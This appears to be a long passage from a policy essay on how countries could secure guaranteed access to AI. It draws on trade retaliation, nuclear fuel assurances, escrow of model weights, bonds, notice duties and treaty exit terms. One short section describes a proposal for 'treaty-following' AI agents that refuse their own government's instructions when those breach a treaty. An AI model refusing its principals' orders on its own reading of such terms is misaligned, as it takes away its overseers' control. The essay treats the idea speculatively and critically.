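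The dispute over the Helms-Burton Act had a more mixed result. Congress passed the act in 1996 to pressure Cuba. Title III lets Americans sue foreign companies that use property Cuba confiscated from them, and Title IV bars those companies' executives from the United States. The EU began a WTO case and passed a "blocking statute" that forbids European companies to comply with the American law and lets them recover in European courts what they lose in American ones. The United States replied that the matter concerned its national security and that the WTO had no authority to judge it.

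Under a deal made in April 1997, the EU suspended its case and the Clinton administration promised to keep suspending the right to sue under Title III, which the act let the president do for six months at a time. A fuller understanding in 1998 called for a change to Title IV, but Congress never passed it. Presidents of both parties still renewed the Title III suspension until 2019, when the Trump administration let it lapse and the lawsuits began.

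European companies gained more than two decades of protection from a threat that the EU never had to carry out. But the panel's authority had expired in April 1998, a year after the EU suspended the case, so to revive the threat in 2019, the EU would have had to start a new case a few months before the Appellate Body stopped working. An AI treaty could avoid this weakness by keeping the right to retaliate in force for as long as the promise it supports.

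### The truce between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States came closest to retaliating as equals in the truce of autumn 2025, when each suspended a new set of export controls for a year. The American measure, the Affiliates Rule, covered any company at least 50 per cent owned by companies on the American blacklist (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). China announced its wider controls on rare earths ten days after the rule took effect. According to National Law Review, China was also to issue general licences to export rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers.

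The suspended American rule was to return to the regulations automatically when the suspension expired, unless BIS extended it. Washington could therefore restore its restrictions by doing nothing, which made its threat more credible than one that needed a new decision.

When the year ended, both sides kept their measures suspended but did not repeal them. BIS extended its suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). China extended its pause on rare earth export curbs to the same date. The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) adds that Beijing kept a 24 per cent tariff on American goods suspended, while a 10 per cent tariff stayed in force. It also reports that Washington held back measures against Chinese shipping and extended 178 tariff exclusions. An article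 in Chinese state media, Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), reports that China's suspensions also covered port fees, export controls on 16 American entities and measures against 11 companies on its blacklist of "unreliable" firms.

China had suspended an older ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. On 24 November it extended that suspension by two months, until 27 January. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes the analyst Bonnie Glaser, who points out that the general licensing rules and the ban on exports to American military users remain in force.

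The threat of mutual harm kept the listed measures suspended for more than a year, despite complaints from both sides. The US Treasury Secretary urged China in early November to carry out its promises "fully and immediately", and a former American official told The National that some in the government thought China had "overpromised and underdelivered". China objected to new American sanctions on two of its companies.

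The truce did much less to prevent measures outside the list. China threatened countermeasures over the November rule on remote access to chips, but eight days after Washington announced the rule, China extended the minerals suspension. The next day Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. China may be saving its response for the January deadline, or it may care more about keeping the truce than about opposing the chip rule. In either case, China's ability to retaliate strongly did not stop the United States from adding an AI control.

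Short extensions also give businesses too little security to depend on a foreign supplier again. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* cites research showing that American firms in the 2018–19 trade war took three years on average to find a new supplier elsewhere in Asia. A company that has paid for such a search has little reason to abandon the new supplier because of a two-month reprieve. If partners of the United States got access to AI on similarly short terms, they would keep paying for substitutes, and Washington would lose the trust that makes restraint worthwhile in the hold-up argument.

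### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has the most developed law for retaliating as a group. Once the Commission thinks that another country is coercing the Union or a member state, Regulation (EU) 2023/2675 sets out these steps:

1. The Commission examines the measure, normally within four months.
2. The Council, where the national governments vote, decides by qualified majority whether the measure is coercion. It should normally take no more than ten weeks.
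3. The Commission asks the other country to stop and offers talks, mediation or adjudication. It normally has up to six months to assess whether countermeasures are justified.
4. If the coercion continues, the Commission adopts countermeasures after a committee of member states has voted on them. They usually take effect within three months.

If every step took its normal maximum time, the EU would respond after about 15 months. The Commission can skip the final warning in justified cases, but it still needs the Council's vote. If the coercion is only a threat, the EU can have countermeasures ready for the day the other country carries it out. The June 2026 directive ended after 18 days, so the instrument is better suited to prolonged pressure than to a sudden cut-off.

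Countermeasures can include trade restrictions and exclusion from EU programmes and public contracts, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts regulation establishing EU’s ‘anti-coercion’ tool* (2023). The annex to the regulation also covers services and intellectual property, which matters against the United States because American technology companies earn so much in Europe. Countermeasures must be proportionate and may not exceed the injury to the EU. This cap is a sensible way to limit escalation, but it may leave L too low when the coercing state gains more than its victim loses.

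The EU had not used the instrument by November 2026. In January the European Parliament called for its use after President Trump threatened to annex Greenland, a Danish territory. The Commission chose to negotiate instead, and Denar reports that Trump later softened his threats. It is hard to say whether the possibility of the EU using the instrument influenced him, since he may have had other reasons.

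*Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 GTPO paper by Lukas Schaupp, explains the hesitation using 27 publicly documented cases of coercion against EU members since 2016. A qualified majority requires at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. The broadest case directly affected seven states, and twelve do not appear in the data. In most cases, starting the process therefore requires votes from governments that were not harmed, even though it may expose their own exporters to retaliation. This is Maggi's free-rider problem inside a single customs union, though states that are not targets can still vote out of solidarity or because they expect to be next.

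Schaupp would let the Commission decide whether coercion has occurred and let the governments control the response. He would also share the costs among member states, and the Commission has announced a solidarity mechanism for that purpose. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) argue in *Europe needs new trade tools* that the real obstacle is political. They credit "credible leverage" for an October 2026 deal in which China agreed to cap its exports of hybrid cars to Europe. They may be right, but that deal came about without the instrument.

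In October 2026, France and Germany proposed reversing the voting rule so that the Commission could start countermeasures unless a qualified majority of governments blocked it. A government that did nothing would in effect support the Commission. The Commission planned to present its own version on 9 December as part of a wider trade package. According to B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026), a Danish report, the tool would let the Commission restrict access to the EU market before an investigation is complete. The trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, called it country-neutral, but most observers expect it to be used mainly against China. The tool would make European retaliation faster, but it would also make the EU better able to act unilaterally.

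### Coalitions and chokepoints

The EU's instrument protects only the Union and its members. If Washington cut off Canada to change a Canadian law, the EU could consult Canada and argue its case in international bodies, but it could not use the instrument on Canada's behalf. If the EU and Canada were both coerced, the regulation directs the Commission to cooperate with Canada and allows a joint response. Wolf, in *EU Anti-Coercion Trade Governance*, recommends that the EU coordinate its countermeasures with close trading partners to make them more effective.

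In *Collective Resilience* (2023), the political scientist Victor Cha proposes that countries China has coerced, or might coerce, pledge to retaliate together if it coerces any one of them. Past and present targets have real power if they act together. Cha finds that they sell China more than $46 billion a year of goods for which they supply over 70 per cent of its imports. In the market-share formula of Clayton and colleagues, with σ at 2, losing 70 per cent of foreign supply would more than triple the price index for that supply.

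Under Cha's plan, as in a military alliance, members may not honour their pledge when the time comes. Australia, for example, would have to give up sales to China because China had punished Lithuania. Members could make the pledge more believable by choosing the goods in advance and agreeing to compensate the exporters. A similar pact against the United States would be harder to form, because many likely members rely on American troops for defence.

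For AI, the most obvious goods to use in retaliation are those the supply chain cannot do without. In June 2026 the essayist Anton Leicht estimated that a frontier laboratory outside the United States would take a $500 billion coalition project. In *The Future's Not Set*, the Substack writer guywj suggests that middle powers first pool their chokepoints and bargain for access to American models. His

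list of chokepoints, which builds on a proposal by Judith Dada, includes ASML's machines from the Netherlands, high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, chipmaking equipment from Japan, and energy from Canada and Norway.

ASML's experience so far is discouraging. It is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, yet guywj concedes that this gave the Netherlands almost no leverage in talks over export controls and attracted more American pressure. Washington could threaten the Netherlands over defence, finance and trade in general. It could also stop American parts from reaching ASML, whose most advanced machines use a light source made in California. A coalition would make such threats less attractive to Washington, which would have to quarrel with several allies at once, but Washington could also buy off the coalition's members one at a time.

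Retaliation would also be slower than an American cut-off, which can take effect in hours. If ASML stopped delivering machines, existing factories would go on making chips, and American AI companies might not notice for a year or more. Refusing to maintain installed machines would hurt sooner. Of the listed goods, withholding memory would probably have the fastest effect, because each advanced AI chip needs it and South Korean companies make most of it, though the American company Micron also makes some. All three measures would hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, or their suppliers, before the US government.

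For these reasons, pooling chokepoints looks more useful for bargaining over a treaty than for punishing a breach. Partners could promise steady supplies of machines and memory in return for steady access to models, much as China and the United States each hold back a measure that hurts the other. Guywj also argues persuasively that pooling chokepoints risks less than building a laboratory. The chokepoints already exist, so a failed attempt would waste some diplomatic effort rather than the hundreds of billions of dollars lost on a failed laboratory.

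### Sanctions against building superintelligence

Some opponents of superintelligence have drafted an agreement under which middle powers would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a state continued forbidden research, members would jointly impose tougher export controls, then targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would fix these stages in advance so that the target knew what to expect and no member faced its retaliation alone.

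The agreement would take effect only once its signatories accounted for at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. The EU and India together would probably narrowly qualify. This threshold deals with part of the free-rider problem, because no country has to bear the cost of sanctions in a coalition too small to matter. It does not stop members from dropping out later, when an embargo starts to hurt their economies.

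If a government believed that superintelligence would give it a permanent advantage over all other states, G in the compliance formula would exceed any loss that trade sanctions could impose. The drafters accept this, and say that even complete isolation might not deter a superpower that thought it was close to superintelligence. They therefore want the coalition to form early, while governments are still unsure what they would gain. They also claim a right of self-defence against the most dangerous research, a claim that faces the same legal objections as the strikes in MIRI's draft.

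Like MIRI's draft, this agreement would conflict with a treaty against coercion if the target had not agreed to stop such research. But here middle powers would apply the pressure, so those that wanted both agreements would need a safety clause that applied to themselves as well as to dominant states.

### Escalation and the weaker side

Critics object that retaliation invites counter-retaliation, and that the weaker side suffers more from both. Suppose a partner loses 1 unit a year from a cut-off and would lose another 0.1 by retaliating. If retaliation succeeds, the partner recovers the 1 unit, but if the dominant state responds with a second cut-off, the partner loses 1 more. Retaliation is then worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds the chance of escalation by more than 0.1. This was plainly not the case for Antigua, though it probably was for the EU in 2003.

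Retaliation can escalate, as it did when Washington and Beijing exchanged tariffs in 2018. In November 2026 China threatened to retaliate against the EU's planned tool before the Commission had proposed it, according to Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade “kill-switch”* (2026). In AI, the dominant state could escalate by extending a ban from one model to all models, or from models to chips.

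Partners can reduce the risk of counter-retaliation by acting with international approval. Across about 2,000 episodes of economic coercion, the targets of sanctions retaliated less often when an international organisation supported the state imposing them, and this support helped weak states more than strong ones. Retaliation was also less likely when the target had something to gain from cooperating. Part of the pattern may arise because organisations support the less provocative measures. But the findings suggest that a small country should retaliate under a treaty body's authority and offer to restore trade as soon as the cut-off ends.

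The critics are right about a middle power acting alone against the United States, because it would usually do better to absorb the loss and find another supplier. Their objection is weaker when a large group has agreed on its response beforehand, because the dominant state would have to escalate against all the members or give way. A treaty could also state that approved retaliation is lawful and that answering it with new restrictions is a further breach. WTO law already works this way, but that did not prevent the tariffs of 2018.

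## Enforcement without retaliation

A small country that loses access to AI can seldom hurt a dominant state much by retaliating. It would do better with an arrangement that made the cut-off harder to carry out, or that made the dominant state lose something automatically if it went ahead. Governments have decades of experience with such arrangements for nuclear fuel, another strategic technology that a few states supply to many.

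### How Washington lost fuel customers

Most power reactors run on enriched uranium. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that reactors need, and enrichment plants raise that share to 2 or 3 per cent. In the early 1970s the United States was the only country that sold enrichment to others on a large scale, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. American policy was to supply foreign reactors for their working lives, on essentially the same terms as American ones.

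The Atomic Energy Commission, which sold the service, ran short of capacity in 1974. It could fuel reactors with a combined output of at most about 320,000 megawatts, but customers had signed or requested contracts for 364,000. In June it stopped signing new contracts, except for provisional ones with Egypt, Israel and Iran that honoured recent presidential promises.

Until then, equal terms had meant first come, first served. Japanese utilities had applied early and European ones mostly in the last month, so under that rule Japan would have received 25 of the 27 firm contracts it wanted and western Europe one of the 33 it wanted. The commission moved six contracts from Japan to France, West Germany, Spain and Puerto Rico. By October all 15 waiting American customers had firm contracts. Of the 78 foreign requests, 33 led to firm contracts and 45 to offers that would take effect only if American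 regulators approved plutonium as a reactor fuel. President Nixon promised to supply those 45 customers in any case, but GAO found that no private company had firmly committed to building the plant that might be needed to supply them. The government then took no new orders for about five years.

Congress unsettled customers again with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which tightened the conditions for exporting nuclear fuel after India's 1974 nuclear test. In a letter to American nuclear regulators, the Department of Energy (1979) reported that a West German utility had cancelled its fuel contract for the Philippsburg-2 reactor in February. Another German contract ended in April, and the department expected to lose two more. The Philippsburg utility turned to the European company Urenco because it feared that the new law would delay its export licences. It had no complaint about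 the fuel or the production schedule. The department proposed a rolling export licence that would always cover the next five years, to match the period for which customers had to commit their orders.

American policy was not the only reason the United States lost its enrichment monopoly, since European consortia had planned their own plants before the shortage of 1974. *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), a law review article, accepts that the monopoly might have ended anyway but argues that American policies hastened its end. The best evidence for this is the German cancellations, in which an ally's utilities left because they feared a delay. The department did not mention any licence that the United States had refused them.

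### Tarapur and the assurances of 2007

India fared worse than Germany. American companies built its Tarapur power station, and a 1963 agreement between the two governments guaranteed the fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* calls this guarantee an anomaly, because other American nuclear agreements only set the terms on which trade may take place. In March 1978 Prime Minister Morarji Desai reminded Parliament that the United States had agreed to supply all of Tarapur's enriched uranium. He said that President Carter had promised the shipments on a visit that January, and that Carter's administration had recommended a licence for 7.6 tonnes (Parliament of India, 1978). But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which issued the licences, had put off its decision.

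The 1978 act required India to open all its nuclear facilities to international inspection. India refused, and the commission would not license more fuel. Carter overrode the commission to allow two more shipments, totaling about 38 tons according to a U.S. Senate hearing record. The House voted to block the shipments, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 against blocking them. American fuel exports to India ended after 1980.

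India lost its US fuel supply despite a written guarantee and a president who wanted to honour it, because Congress had changed the law. France then supplied the Tarapur plant until 1995, when France adopted the same inspection rule as the United States. China and Russia supplied it later. A second supplier protects a customer only until the suppliers agree on a common policy.

When the two governments negotiated a new agreement in 2007, India wanted protection against a repeat. Article 5(6) records four American assurances:

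- The United States is willing to write fuel assurances into the agreement itself.
- It will join India in seeking a fuel supply agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
- It will support an Indian effort to build a strategic reserve against disruption over the lifetime of India's reactors.
- If supply still fails, the two governments will convene friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore it.

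Indian officials thought these fuel promises bound the United States, because India had accepted binding inspections in return. The Indian government had told its political allies that approval by Congress would make the agreement part of "the supreme Law of the Land" (Varadarajan, 2008, *U.S. delivers 123 blow to India*). On 10 September 2008, President Bush told Congress that the promises were "political commitments" and that the agreement did not make them legally binding, because it was only a framework (Bush, 2008, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). India replied that it would be guided by the agreement alone (Varadarajan, 2008, *India reacts to Bush kick*). When Bush signed the law approving the agreement in October, he said that it did not change the fuel promises, which left each government with its own reading (Bush, 2008).

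According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department narrowed the assurances further by saying that they covered only disruptions that were not India's fault. They would therefore lapse if the United States ended the agreement over another Indian nuclear test. The department never said how large a reserve it would support. Either government could end the agreement on a year's notice and, after consultations, stop supplies before the year was over.

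According to the Arms Control Association, Indian officials did insist on one safeguard, a right to take corrective measures if fuel deliveries stopped. This implied that India's duty to keep its reactors under inspection depended on supply. A partner country could do the same in an AI agreement. Malaysia, for example, could have made its alignment with American export controls conditional on its own access to chips.

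### A fuel bank of last resort

The IAEA's fuel bank, at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, relies on stored fuel instead of promises. It holds 90 metric tons of low-enriched uranium, which the IAEA estimates could power a large city for three years. In 2006, the American nuclear security non-profit NTI and the investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million for the bank on condition that others gave $100 million. The European Union, the United States, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Norway and the United Arab Emirates had met that condition by 2009, and the bank began operating in 2019.

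According to The Times of Central Asia, a country may buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply and it cannot get fuel on the market, from another state or by any other means. The IAEA says the buyer must also have a comprehensive inspection agreement with the agency and comply with it. India, the customer in the best-known supply dispute, has no such agreement, so the bank would not help it.

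Who owns the reserve also matters. The Diplomat (2019) contrasts the Kazakh bank, which the IAEA owns and operates, with a similar reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, which Russia owns. A country in a dispute with Russia could rely more safely on the IAEA's bank. The IAEA still needed suppliers to fill it, and it says a Russian plant enriched the second shipment, but suppliers cannot withhold uranium they have already delivered.

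No country had asked for fuel from the IAEA's low-enriched uranium bank when The Astana Times published *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. This may be because the bank discourages cut-offs or because the market has worked. An American official quoted in World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank* described the bank as insurance against sudden disruption and "not the first place you go". There is also little evidence that such guarantees persuade countries to stay dependent. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* reviews American efforts during the 1970s in Iran, South Korea, Pakistan and the German–Brazilian nuclear deal, and finds optimism about them misplaced.

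### What a guarantee of AI access would contain

Uranium keeps for decades, and a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel already inside it, whereas an AI model goes out of date within months and can't run without chips and electricity. Leicht concludes that "you can't stockpile AI capability", which is true of the newest capability, but a stored model can still do whatever it did when it was stored. That may be enough for a hospital that uses it to summarise patient records. It would be much less useful to a bank defending itself against attackers with newer models.

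A treaty therefore has to protect a continuing service. Drafters could start with the old American promise of equal terms for foreign and domestic customers. The June 2026 directive would have breached such a rule because its wording restricted only foreigners. But the 1974 allocation shows that "equal" can mean several things when supply runs short, so the treaty would need a formula, such as cutting every country's supply in proportion to its use over the previous year.

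Equal terms also leave a partner dependent. AI developers commonly forbid all customers from using their models to build competing ones, and this hurts a country that wants its own model more than it hurts an American bank. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht says that any frontier project outside the United States would probably need American coding agents to get started, as well as about 3 million advanced chips. A partner that wanted the option of independence would have to negotiate specifically for the right to use American models to build its own.

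A notice period would give customers time to move, and would help more if the supplier also had to keep serving existing users, at their present volume and price, while they built or bought a replacement. In the earlier example, the supplier could extract up to 50 from a dependent partner, because the service was worth 80 and a hurried replacement only 30. If service continued until the partner had finished a proper system worth 70, the supplier could extract only 10. The partner would then rely on the supplier even if it thought exploitation very likely. This assumes that a system begun later would be as good as one begun now, which becomes less plausible the longer the partner waits.

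Existing users could not always keep the same model, because a government may have to withdraw one with a dangerous flaw. The supplier could then have a duty to provide them with the best earlier version without the flaw. This duty would have been easy to meet in June 2026, when Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The strongest form of the guarantee would put the model on machines in the partner's territory. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the countries hosting the data-centre boom will shape who controls AI and how people use it. Hosting gives a country that control only if local staff can run the model without the developer's help, because an American developer must obey American orders wherever its servers are. A local operator would need its own copy of the weights, the keys to decrypt them and enough spare parts to keep the chips working. American officials would object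 because a thief or a hostile government might copy the weights.

### Trading data centres for access

Leicht proposes that middle powers offer AI developers computing power, which the developers badly need, in exchange for guaranteed access to AI. A government and a developer would sign a long-term framework agreement built around data centres. The government would receive specified AI services for its own use, and the agreement would set the conditions and guarantees under which the country's companies bought access. He regards schemes such as OpenAI's Stargate projects abroad as early versions of this arrangement, but thinks they are too limited to supply whole economies.

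He sorts the risks to an importer by how serious they are. A developer might raise its prices or quietly supply a weaker model, so importers should remain able to switch. Data centres should run models from more than one developer, and important software should work with any of them. For the same reason, importers should want general-purpose chips, though developers may prefer to install chips of their own design, which tie the customer to them.

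A shortage is harder to guard against. Computing power has many uses, so a developer may move it from foreign customers to a training run or to users at home, and it can always blame technical constraints that no contract foresaw. Leicht recommends buying from data centres in several countries and building some at home. He thinks full protection against a complete cut-off would cost too much. Instead, he suggests running the most sensitive government systems in secure domestic facilities and keeping a second-rank developer such as Mistral in business as a shared fallback for allied countries. That developer would resemble the fuel bank in Kazakhstan, except that its sponsors would have to pay for new models every year instead of buying one stock of fuel.

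The exchange protects a country well against the developer, which risks losing data centres it needs if it breaks the agreement. It protects less well against the American government, which can order the company to stop service and would not itself lose the capacity. A right to take over the site if service stopped for more than a few days would help, because the host government could then run another model, such as an open one, on the same chips. Washington would probably resist such a clause, and could refuse to license the chips if the clause stayed in. Countries without spare electricity or land would have little to offer in exchange.

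### Escrow, bonds and prepaid damages

A partner can also ask the dominant state to give up something in advance. In an escrow, a third party holds an asset and hands it over when a stated event occurs. With a bond, the state forfeits a sum of money if it breaks a promise. With prepaid damages, the state pays the possible victim at the start.

| Device | Who holds it | What releases it | How the dominant state could defeat it |
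|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights in escrow | A neutral body, with keys split among several states | A cut-off longer than a set number of days | Forbid the deposit or its updates; withhold chips |
| Posted bond | A bank outside the dominant state | A tribunal's award | Freeze the account, refuse to refill it, or accept the loss |
| Prepaid damages | The partner | Nothing; the partner already has the money | Refuse to pay in advance; take the money back through tariffs |

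Companies already use escrow for ordinary software. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if it had to suspend its services in Europe. Model weights are harder to deposit safely, because one stolen copy could be worth billions of dollars and nobody can recall a copy after its release. The holder could encrypt the weights and divide the key so that, say, three of five states had to agree to use it. The holder would also have to run the deposited model regularly and compare it with the one on sale, because a developer under government pressure might deposit an inferior copy.

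Escrow also has a legal weakness. The deposit is itself an export, so the American government could forbid it, or allow the first deposit and block every later version. The treaty would have to permit all updates in advance. The partner would also need chips to run the model after its release. Escrow could then keep essential services going for perhaps a year or two, roughly what the fuel bank offers a reactor owner.

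The 1981 agreement that freed the American hostages in Tehran is a large-scale precedent for bonds. Iran placed $1 billion of its frozen assets in an account at a Dutch bank to pay American claims. A tribunal in The Hague decided the claims, and Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. American claimants received more than $2 billion. Iran nonetheless let the balance fall below the minimum in the 1990s, and it had agreed to the account only because Washington already held its money. No partner of the United States has comparable control over American assets.

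The size of the bond is also a problem. Suppose the supplier would gain 50 by breaking the promise, as in the worked example, and the tribunal would release the bond after only half of all breaches. The bond would have to be at least 100, or five times the supplier's fee. The real cost would be much smaller because the money could earn interest, but Congress would have to vote for the whole sum. The bank should also hold the money in a currency other than the dollar, because Washington can block most large dollar payments.

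Prepaid damages avoid the need for a tribunal. A supplier could pay the partner 30 at the start, and the partner could repay 3 for each year of uninterrupted service. If the supplier cut it off after four years, the partner would keep the remaining 18. But the sum shrinks as the partner becomes more dependent, so the protection is weakest when a cut-off would hurt most. The parties could fix this by delaying all repayment until the partner had a working alternative. They would also have to define an interruption precisely, or the partner might call a brief technical fault a breach and keep the money.

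The government should pay for the bond or the damages, at least when the cut-off follows its own order. If Anthropic had posted a bond in 2026, the June directive would have cost it the money. That would have given Anthropic a strong reason to contest the order, but the Commerce Department, which issued it, would have lost nothing.

### AI systems that refuse to break a treaty

A more speculative idea is to build treaty compliance into the AI systems that governments use. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that would obey their government's instructions except where these breached a designated treaty. The proposal responds partly to the fear that a leading state will promise to share the benefits of AI, then break that promise once its lead has grown. Agents that handled export licences, for example, could refuse to cut off exports when the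 treaty forbade it.

At present a government could easily get round this constraint by having a human official issue the order. The constraint would matter only if the government could no longer act without its agents. Even then, partners would have to verify that it used no other agents, and the agents would have to interpret vague terms such as "essential security interests". The proposal would require solving technical and legal problems that nobody has yet solved.

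### Notice of confidential orders

Procedural duties are less burdensome than any of these devices, and they suit the American system of private letters. When a government orders a company to restrict foreign access, the treaty could require that government to notify the affected governments in confidence within a day or so. The notice would give the legal basis, the services and users affected, and the conditions for lifting the order. Governments already share this kind of information in confidence. The roughly 40 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, tell one another about certain export licences they have refused, usually within 30 to 60 days.

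Officials could evade the duty to notify by making a request instead of an order. The treaty would have to cover requests too, and it could protect a company's right to tell its customers about them. Companies that depend on government contracts may still keep quiet. Anthropic announced the June directive within hours, so foreign governments would have learned little more from a required notice than the reasons for the directive.

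### Review by American courts

A court could check whether the reasons were any good, but American law makes this difficult for export controls. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that law. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its powers, as Legion LegalTech did, or violated the Constitution, but the company usually cannot win by showing that the evidence was poor.

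Xiaomi's experience shows how much the exemption matters. In January 2021 the Defense Department put the Chinese phone maker on a list of alleged military companies, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. That list had no such exemption. About eight weeks later, in March, a federal judge suspended the designation because the evidence was inadequate, even though the case concerned national security and the company came from a rival state. The department agreed to drop the designation in May. Judges would probably defer more to the government over a dangerous model, and eight weeks is three times as long as the June directive lasted. Still, an agency that expected to have to show a judge its evidence would be less likely to act without any.

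A treaty might not let part
ners' companies sue under it in American courts. Congress has ruled out such suits for trade agreements. Under the 1994 law that put the WTO agreements into effect, American law prevails over the agreements in a conflict, and only the US government may sue under them. The law approving the USMCA has similar limits. Senate approval would not necessarily make a treaty enforceable in American courts. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice about Mexican prisoners bound the United States internationally, but that American courts could not enforce it without a statute.

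Congress would therefore have to create a right to sue in the law that approved an AI treaty. It might accept a narrow right, under which a judge could order BIS to state its reasons or to reconsider a decision unsupported by evidence, but not to allow a model's export. Foreign customers would need express permission to sue, since courts often doubt whether people outside the United States can invoke American constitutional rights.

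### Leaving the treaty

These protections do little if the dominant state can leave the treaty on short notice. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can generally leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the other parties agree, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A dominant state is unlikely to sign on those terms, so the treaty will probably need an exit clause, and the drafters must decide how much notice it requires.

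Lennart Finke surveys treaty exit terms in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 ran for about 14 years, after which any party could end it on two years' notice without giving a reason. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons let a party leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Paris climate agreement required a state to wait three years and then give a year's notice, and the United States has used this exit process twice.

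For an agreement that limits AI development, Finke recommends a five-year term and four months' notice for withdrawal because of extraordinary events. He imagines a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips for a very large training run and begins to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member must be free to respond within that time. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements that other researchers had analysed.

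A treaty that secures access needs a longer notice period than Finke's four months, which protect a departing state from falling behind an outsider. Notice in an access treaty protects the customers left behind, who need time to replace what they are losing. The same construction figures therefore support a slow exit, since Finke reports that the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, and a partner would also have to find chips and a model. Two years, as in the naval treaty, would be a sensible minimum for chips and hosted capacity. Six months might be enough for everyday models that have close substitutes.

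The dominant state does not need a quick exit from an access treaty either. Continuing to sell to its partners does not by itself make it fall behind a rival, and a security exception would already cover an urgent danger. Even Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state could build frontier AI. His five-year term also suits an access treaty poorly, because a company planning a ten-year investment would have to expect new demands when the treaty came up for renewal halfway through.

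The treaty must also guarantee supply during the notice period, which the 2007 agreement with India did not. Investment treaties offer a better example. Under the 2012 US model treaty, investments made before a treaty ends stay protected for ten more years. An AI treaty could do the same for existing users, so that withdrawal at first affected only new customers. It could also keep any bond in place until that period ended. A government determined to cut off its partners might ignore these duties too, but it could not easily switch off a model that partners were already running on their own machines.
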